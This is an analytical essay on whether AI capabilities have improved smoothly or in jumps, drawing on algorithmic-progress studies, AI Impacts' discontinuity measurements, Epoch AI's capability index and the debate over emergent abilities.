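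OpenAI trained transformers on next-word prediction. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion with nearly the same design. A model with only this training continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Instruction training corrects this by showing the model good answers written by people and then rewarding the answers people prefer. When OpenAI tested the method in 2022, its raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November, ChatGPT offered a similarly trained model in a free chat window. Developers had been able to pay for access to comparable models for months, so ChatGPT's release was a much bigger jump in use than in capability.

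Reasoning models followed in September 2024, during a year when progress in general also sped up. They learn by trying problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that reach a correct answer. Reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, was decades old, but the researcher Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it needs a model good enough to earn some reward. A model that solves one problem in a million will probably learn nothing from a thousand attempts, while one that solves one in twenty will get about fifty successes to learn from. Some of the apparent suddenness therefore came from an old method becoming usable.

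A model becomes an agent when its harness lets it search the web, run programs and edit files, and returns the results so the model can decide what to do next.

| Step | Main older ingredient | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Neural language models | Next-word prediction | New idea: learned descriptions of words |
| Attention in translation | Neural language models | New idea: looking back at the relevant words |
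| Transformer | Attention | New design from a known part |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Transformer | Mostly size and data |
| Instruction training | Learning from human preferences, shown in 2017 on games and simulated robots | New use of a known method |
| ChatGPT | Instruction-trained models | Better packaging and free access |
| Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning, prompts asking for step-by-step answers | New training recipe from known parts |
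| Tools and agents | Ordinary software | Packaging at first, later also training in using tools |

"Just autocomplete" is therefore accurate about the ancestry of chatbots and about what a language model produces at each step. It leaves out at least two new ideas and the later training, which teaches the model to predict a good answer or a successful solution instead of the most likely continuation. The claim that ChatGPT came from nowhere is less accurate, since every technical part of it was in use before its release.

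### How much the algorithms contributed

"Familiar" ingredients may have improved smoothly or in steps, and computer science offers evidence of both. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers for 113 families of algorithms. A family consists of the known methods for solving one problem exactly. Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because somebody replaced a method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Within a family, improvements were large and infrequent, whereas computer chips had improved smoothly.

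The size of a step also depends on the size of the problem. Suppose a new method needs log₂ *n* operations where the old one needed *n*. With 4 items, it needs 2 operations instead of 4, a twofold gain. With 16 items the gain is fourfold, and with a million it is about 50,000-fold. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware for problems with a thousand items, but 43% had for problems with a billion. A discovery may therefore matter little at first and a great deal once people have more data.

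In an earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace found that in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation, software had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, and that most improvements were incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve over the years. Her findings can be reconciled with Sherry and Thompson's because they recorded single mathematical steps, while a working chess program contains many methods and its strength averages over them. Software and hardware may not be independent causes of progress. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggests that decent ideas for algorithms are always available, and that faster computers let people try more of them.

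Progress in language models is harder to trace to its causes, because developers change the design, the data and the scale together. In a well-known paper, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify which changes were responsible. It measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10× if training with the change takes a tenth of the computation to reach the same result.

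They began with a small modern transformer and put older components back one at a time. Most of the modern components were worth less than 2× each. The full modern model gained 7.9× over an LSTM, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, brought the total to about 76× and left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

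Gundlach and colleagues found much of it by repeating the comparison at different scales. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. The refinements that researchers made to it after 2017 showed no such growth. The other change with a growing benefit was a correction in 2022 to the rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the measurements give this breakdown, in which the shares are of the logarithm because the gains multiply:

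| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes that help mainly at large scale account for 88% of the gain. Someone training a small model in 2023 would have gained perhaps 20×, which is less than hardware improved over a decade.

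A single invention can therefore look like steady algorithmic progress for as long as spending on computers keeps rising. A company that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only bought more computers would seem to improve its algorithms every year if one compared its models with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers of the same size.

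The same figures help to check Christiano's view that the transformer mattered less than making models larger. At 2017 budgets, the transformer's estimated gain was about 77×. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain matched around three years of that growth. That is a large step for one design, though computing budgets grew ten-million-fold over the decade. The estimate compares the transformer with a standard LSTM of a type available in 2012, so the gain over the best rival in 2017 was presumably smaller.

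The breakdown is only as reliable as its extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The research group Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study, which gave higher totals, for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude (*The least understood driver of AI progress*). The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the estimated difference in slope between the two designs is changed by 25%, but that does not show that the slopes stay constant so far beyond the tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scale as established. It infers that in the chain reactions Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about, developers might have to wait for enough computing power to benefit from much better algorithms, even if automated research produced them at once.

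Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with old and new designs on old and new collections of text. Moving from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a gain of 12×, and updating the design gave 3.7×. Doing both gave only about 15×, rather than the 44× expected from multiplying the two, which is another reason not to combine gains measured in separate tests. The models were small and the test questions were easy. Patel and Han also suspect that new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

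Cost comparisons point to a similar mixture. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and in 2026 a program called nanochat matched its score for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the reduction might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from tuning the software to the machine. These figures are guesses that multiply to the right total. Byrnes also notes that instruction training, reasoning and tools don't fit on a scale of efficiency, because they change what a model can be used for. Without instruction training, a chatbot might predict the next word just as well but be useless to most of its users.

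### AlexNet as a possible counter-example

AlexNet is a good candidate for a recent advance that broke with the past. ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs. The best entry got 28.2% wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, got 16.4% wrong, while every other team got more than 25% wrong. According to the blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, on Entropic Thoughts, only one or two entries that year used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and almost all did the next year.

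Yet most of AlexNet's parts were old. Its main component was the convolutional layer, which detects a small pattern wherever it appears in an image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* traces that approach to LeNet, a network from 1998. The ImageNet pictures dated from 2009. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* lists 60 million parameters, an efficient program for graphics chips, a type of artificial neuron that trains faster, and a new method of preventing the network from memorising its examples. Nobody had yet combined the other parts at this size on so many pictures, which became practical only when the pictures and fast enough chips were both available.

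AlexNet was a real jump in image recognition. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 the next year. That is almost four years of progress in one, or about three years more than expected. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives three years on this scale, but four on a logarithmic scale and six using the reciprocal of the error rate. Only two earlier contests define the trend, so nobody can say which scale is right.

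AlexNet is therefore a counter-example to the claim that progress is always smooth, but fairly weak evidence against the claim that advances come from familiar parts. It fits Christiano's account of AlphaGo, in which a few years' worth of progress comes at once because few people have been working on the winning approach. After 2012 many people worked on AlexNet's approach, and further gains came steadily. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every fifteen months.

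## Measuring whether progress jumped

The calculation that put AlexNet about three years ahead of its trend works for any technology with data on past performance. AI Impacts used it to find out how often technological progress jumps, hoping to learn what to expect from AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) illustrates the method with a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year. The last record was 600 units, and five years later a new invention reaches 800.

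1. Choose a measure and collect the best result at each date.
2. Decide what shape the earlier trend has and calculate its yearly rate, which here is 2 units.
3. Divide the new gain by the old rate. A gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress.
4. Subtract the five years that actually passed, which leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth between 10 and 100 years of progress, and large if it is worth more. A researcher then judges whether it is robust, meaning that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. A 200-year discontinuity after a few scattered records may fail this test because the old trend was unclear.

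AI Impacts (2019) points out that, because of the subtraction, a field that stagnates for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day has a discontinuity of zero. Observers would probably still call it a jump.

Measuring a jump requires judgement, mostly in choosing the shape of the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which was a jump whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential. If it was linear, power rose each year by 0.0015 times that of TNT, and the bomb came about three million years early. If it was exponential, power quadrupled every thousand years, and the bomb came about 5,600 years early. AI Impacts, using the full record, estimates about 7,000 years.

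The steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, is harder to judge. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the growth of British warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinitely steep at a particular date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been earlier, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about that many years later. That prediction is absurd, so the hyperbola is a poor baseline even if it fits the earlier data well.

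### Ten large jumps, and many inventions without one

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
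| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
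| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Forty-eight more departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the earlier records were so unclear that Grace did not find the departures remarkable. So only 15 of the 63 events clearly broke with an established trend.

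Some famous inventions caused no jump on the measures that AI Impacts tried. Penicillin did not produce even a ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and breech-loading rifles fired no faster than some guns that already existed. Particle accelerators and chess programs also improved without any discontinuity of ten years or more.

Other inventions jumped on only one measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A ship took over a week, but it would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power per pound, yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. For any important invention, somebody who tries enough measures can probably find one that jumped and one that didn't. It is therefore best to choose a measure for its importance, before looking at the results.

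Several of the jumps came with a faster rate of progress. The highest known temperature for superconduction had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year around the time of YBa₂Cu₃O₇. In 1956 a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. In such cases the size of the first step is a poor measure of how much changed, because the faster rate soon adds more than the step did.

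### How common jumps are

AI Impacts' main page lists 38 trends, of which 12 (32%) contain at least one large, robust discontinuity. As AI Impacts says, this is something like an upper limit on the share of technologies that jump, because the researchers looked specifically for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then investigated the promising ones.

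Even on these trends, large jumps were rare. Large, robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points and accounted for 14% of the total progress on an average trend. Without other evidence, a new AI system that sets a record is probably not a century ahead of its trend.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of these big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, so he estimated that around 10% of technologies had a large, robust jump.

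Sempere's sample is less biased, but his judgements are less reliable, since he did not collect data or calculate trends. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. AI Impacts had also studied seven of the cases he rated as likely big jumps, and had measured a discontinuity in only three. The Wikipedia list isn't a random sample either, because its editors had reason to include inventions that made a visible difference. Together, the two counts suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. Sempere raised his estimate to 30% for AI, but admitted that he had no principled way of doing so.

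### Putting AI systems on one scale

Applying the method to AI requires a measure that stays usable for years, and single benchmarks rarely do. Early models score close to zero, and within a year or two the best models score close to 100%, after which the benchmark can't tell them apart. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The technique resembles one that examiners use to compare candidates who have answered different questions. Its basic formula is

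P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

- P(correct) is the probability that a model answers a question correctly.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

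A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the basis of the ECI, applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so the left side becomes the model's score.

The formula lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose *a* is 1 throughout and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A takes only this benchmark and scores 50%, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its ability is 2, because σ(2) = 0.88. Model B also takes a hard benchmark and scores 27%. Since σ(−1) = 0.27, the hard benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, at 4. Model C's ability is therefore 4 units higher than Model A's.

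With real data, the links conflict slightly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and the ECI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A single number can't describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general ability predicted. They also found that several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did better. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the ECI without any change in the models. Most available benchmarks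 test mathematics, programming and other reasoning, so a jump in the ECI mainly reflects improvement in those areas.

### How far ahead o1 was

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a jump. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released on 17 December 2024, scores 142.67 in Epoch AI's table. The best non-reasoning model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was released six days earlier and scores 135.16. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so o1's lead of 7.51 points put it about 1.25 years ahead of them.

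This comparison differs slightly from AI Impacts' method, which measures each record from the previous one, whatever kind of system set it. The previous record was 136.64, set by o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model released that September. Measured from that score, o1 gained a year of progress in about a quarter of a year, so it was about 0.7 years ahead. But that treats o1-mini as part of the old trend. If both releases are counted as a single jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, together they were about 1.6 years ahead.

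The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 124.3 to 136.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The lead is 0.7 years using the closest ends of the two intervals and 3.2 years using the furthest ends. By AI Impacts' standard, none of these figures amounts to a discontinuity.

The ten-year cut-off doesn't suit this series, however. AI Impacts applied it to trends that often ran for centuries, whereas Epoch AI's non-reasoning trend covers less than two years. Projecting ten years of progress at the old rate would mean extending that trend to more than five times its length, and nobody knows whether the rate would have held. At 6 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would also require a step of 60 points. LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, is only 47 points below o1, so even a leap from LLaMA-7B to o1 in a single release would not count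 as a discontinuity under this cut-off, which makes it too strict to be useful here.

One question to ask about a short series is whether the new score lies outside the normal scatter around the trend. In mid-December 2024, Epoch AI's 90% prediction band for the next record-setting non-reasoning model ran from about 129 to 139, and o1 scored well above it. o1-mini's September score had been inside the band. Epoch AI also used later models to draw the band, so the comparison benefits somewhat from hindsight, but o1 still looks like a real departure from the trend.

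The other question is whether the lead is large enough to matter to the people who use the measure. According to Ho and colleagues, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units was about four months of progress. A lead of 1.25 years is large when the best models are that close, though it would be trivial in bridge-building.

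### The change of rate after 2024

The larger gain came from faster progress after o1. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.48. If progress had continued from Gemini 2.0 Flash at 6 points a year, the best score by then would have been about 144. Claude Fable 5 was therefore 18 points, or three years, ahead of the old trend. About 7.5 of those points came from o1's initial lead and nearly 11 from the faster rate.

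If both rates continued, the lead over the old trend would pass ten years around mid-2031, even if no model was as much as one year ahead of its predecessor. A method that detects only jumps would miss this trend break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test so far. It compares eight curves on four measures. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola, and include a line with a bend and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. One measure is an index of mathematics benchmarks, and another is an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks. The other two are the ECI and the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

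A curve with more adjustable parts can usually fit past data better, whether or not it describes anything real. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation at a time until the data ran out. The pair of separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had.

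WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training by reward works well, so we can't assume that progress in writing or legal advice sped up as much.

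Even where the acceleration is clear, its size and date depend on the analysis:

| Analysis | Curve | Speed-up | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | One line with a bend | 1.95× | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI data to December 2025 | One line with a bend | 1.85× (8 to 15 points a year) | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI data to August 2026 | Two separate lines | about 2.3× (6 to 14 points a year) | September 2024, by assumption |
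| Epoch AI, WeirdML | One straight line | none | none |

The analysis of data from 2021 to December 2025 found a higher rate before the change because progress was apparently faster in 2021 than in 2023. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up. The interval for its date, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the first reasoning model was released, so on this analysis reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

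That conclusion may come from the choice of curve. A line with a bend is continuous, so it can't represent a sudden step. If the scores did step up in September 2024, the best-fitting line would probably bend upward some months earlier to reach them. Fitting the two separate lines allows a step, but it means assuming from the start that reasoning models made the difference.

The scores of the non-reasoning models give some reason to doubt this assumption. The best of them improved by only 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At the slower rate, o1 was 2.5 years ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but at the faster rate it was only 0.7 years ahead. Several of these scores are uncertain by four points or more, so the contrast may be partly noise, but it suggests that something besides reasoning sped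 up in 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division isn't clean, because developers also started to use more reward-based training and more computing power for each answer within the same few months.

Several curves that bend upwards smoothly predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines on some measures. If one of these curves is right, progress has been accelerating all along, with no particular moment when it changed.

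### How soon one could notice

A trend break is easier to see years later than while it is happening. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect one by simulating scores for imaginary models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

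They also simulated worlds with no acceleration, and the method reported one anyway in 38% of cases on average. Suppose a doubling has a 10% chance of happening in some period and the method catches 90% of real doublings. Of 100 such periods, 10 contain a doubling, and the method detects 9 of them. It also raises about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so only about one alarm in five is real. If a doubling had a 50% chance instead, about 70% of alarms would be real. The general arguments about gradual and sudden progress therefore still matter when the data arrive, because they affect how likely a doubling seemed beforehand.

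Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further, not as proof. On the real scores, it found the speed-up of 1.95×, just short of the 2× they had set as the threshold for an acceleration, so a strict reading would be that no acceleration had happened. Reporting the size of the change and its uncertainty is more informative than reporting whether it met the threshold.

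### The plateau that was due in summer 2026

The same data can support a forecast that progress is about to slow down. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that the time horizons it measured were growing exponentially, doubling about every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster until its midpoint and then levels off. They dated the midpoint to 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

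Their S-curve fits the 15 models in their data much more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they acknowledge that the comparison favours the S-curve, because they chose it to minimise this error and METR did not choose its curve that way. Squared errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the newest models. Misjudging a 160-minute horizon by a tenth adds 256 to the total, while overestimating an early model's nine-second horizon tenfold adds less than 2. METR used logarithms, so a tenfold error counts equally at any length.

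An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is around June 2025. METR's estimates for the best models at that time were about 90 to 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model that Ge and colleagues used, and Epoch AI's copy of the METR data puts it at 289 minutes. The interval for that estimate is wide, from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this one model counts against the curve but doesn't refute it.

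Ge and colleagues base their main argument on a second model, which treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning training added to it, each with its own S-curve. When the first levels off, the second can keep the product growing almost exponentially, so observers see no slowdown until the last curve flattens. They put the midpoint of the curve for basic models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough arrives.

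The ECI scores for that summer fit either view. From February to June 2026 the best score rose from 156.2 to 162.5, faster than the long-run rate, but the plateau model also allowed growth until then. After Claude Fable 5 in June, no model in Epoch AI's table set a new record by mid-August, though two came within about 1.5 points. A two-month gap is normal, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record. Claude Fable 5's score was also still inside the 90% band for the continuing trend, though it would have dropped out by mid-September.

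GPT-6 Astra arrived that month, too late for the table. Its best score on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness was about twice the best earlier score that OpenAI listed. That is hard to reconcile with a general plateau, although Astra barely moved Artificial Analysis's broader index. Ge and colleagues could reply that Astra contains a new breakthrough. Unless someone defines a breakthrough beforehand, continued growth can't refute their model. They offered it as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Its more lasting use is as a warning that several curves that imply very different futures can fit the same past data.

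### A steady rate inside one company

Google DeepMind checked whether its own work had accelerated. Alongside its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, the company reported that its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, not to AI speeding up the research. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

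An above-trend score in October counts against a plateau in the summer, at least at this company. The steady rate is also some evidence against the view that AI was already setting off a rapid chain reaction in research. But it doesn't show that AI was contributing little. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need increasing help from AI to keep its rate constant. The steady rate is therefore consistent with a claim by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders. In an interview that The News International reported in November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

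Whether progress looks steady also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models has been straight since September 2024, so anyone who began measuring then would report a steady rate, even though it is more than twice the rate of the earlier trend line.

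## Why steady improvement can produce sudden results

The publisher in the translation example saw no benefit for three years and then stopped needing revisers, although the program had improved by the same amount every year. Many apparent jumps in AI may have similar causes, and one can check for each of them. A test may give no credit for partial success, or all its questions may be about equally hard. Users may ignore a tool until it is worth using, and companies may save up improvements and release them together.

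### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*³⁰, if its errors are independent.

| Accuracy per step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong steps | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Success on the whole task | 4% | 21% | 74% |

Going from 0.95 to 0.99 per step is a slightly smaller gain than going from 0.90 to 0.95, but it raises the success rate for the whole task by 53 percentage points instead of 17. Someone who sees only the finished tasks might think the model had suddenly learned the job.

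Marking each step separately shows whether the underlying improvement was steady. If only whole-task scores are available for a 30-step task, the 30th root of the success rate gives a rough estimate of accuracy per step. Errors tend to cluster in the same attempts, so more attempts are free of errors than the formula predicts. A short test can also make a model look incapable when it is only very unreliable. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a 20-question test.

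The whole-task score is a poor guide to how fast the model is improving, but it is still valid and matters to anyone who needs the finished result.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they had 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers thought the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the computation.

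Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation themselves. On six of the tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the correct answers, even among models too small to score above chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to write a long answer that one mistake could spoil.

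*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that multiple-choice marking has a threshold too. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.40 to 0.49 to 0.51, its marks are 0, 0 and 1.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems. When each answer was scored only as right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the score counted the errors within the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Testing on many more problems showed that even the smallest model beat chance at getting whole answers right.

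They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 scoring rules, and two all-or-nothing rules accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier analysis had labelled emergent. They replaced the multiple-choice mark for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which is the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsher scoring rule. They knew of no earlier reports of jumps in those networks.

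This probably explains many of the published cases, but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show sudden jumps when the scoring rule is changed. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence. The formula divides the total change in score by the median step from one model size to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is below their cut-off for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

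*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, performance improved only after the prediction error fell below a certain level. This was true of the Brier score and the probability given to the right answer, as well as of accuracy.

Some abrupt changes may be partly due to luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting values. When these models added longer numbers, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. Suppose the chance of landing in the better cluster is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A company that trains one model of each size is likely to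 see an abrupt change somewhere, while the average over many runs would rise smoothly. Retraining each model with new seeds would reveal the smooth trend, but developers can rarely afford to do this for their largest models.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A scoring rule can't easily explain these simultaneous changes, but the models were small and vocabulary is far simpler than a useful skill.

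No formula settles what counts as mastering a task, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute depends partly on this question. A model that gets four of the five digits in a sum right receives most of the partial credit, but one may doubt that it can add.

A sharp curve is therefore weak evidence of a sharp change inside a model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for such a change is stronger if the jump still appears with a different scoring rule, a different part of the data and a different prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

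### Tests whose questions are equally hard

If a model can solve problems one level harder each year, its score rises by 10 points a year on a test with one problem at each of ten levels. On a test with ten problems all at level 7, it scores 0% for six years and 100% in the seventh.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was more like the second test. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each problem was based on several weeks of research and had an answer that a program could check. When Epoch AI released the test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

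Those later scores come from a corrected test. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the original answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the first version. The errors can't explain an early score as low as 5%, but they mean the early and later scores aren't strictly comparable.

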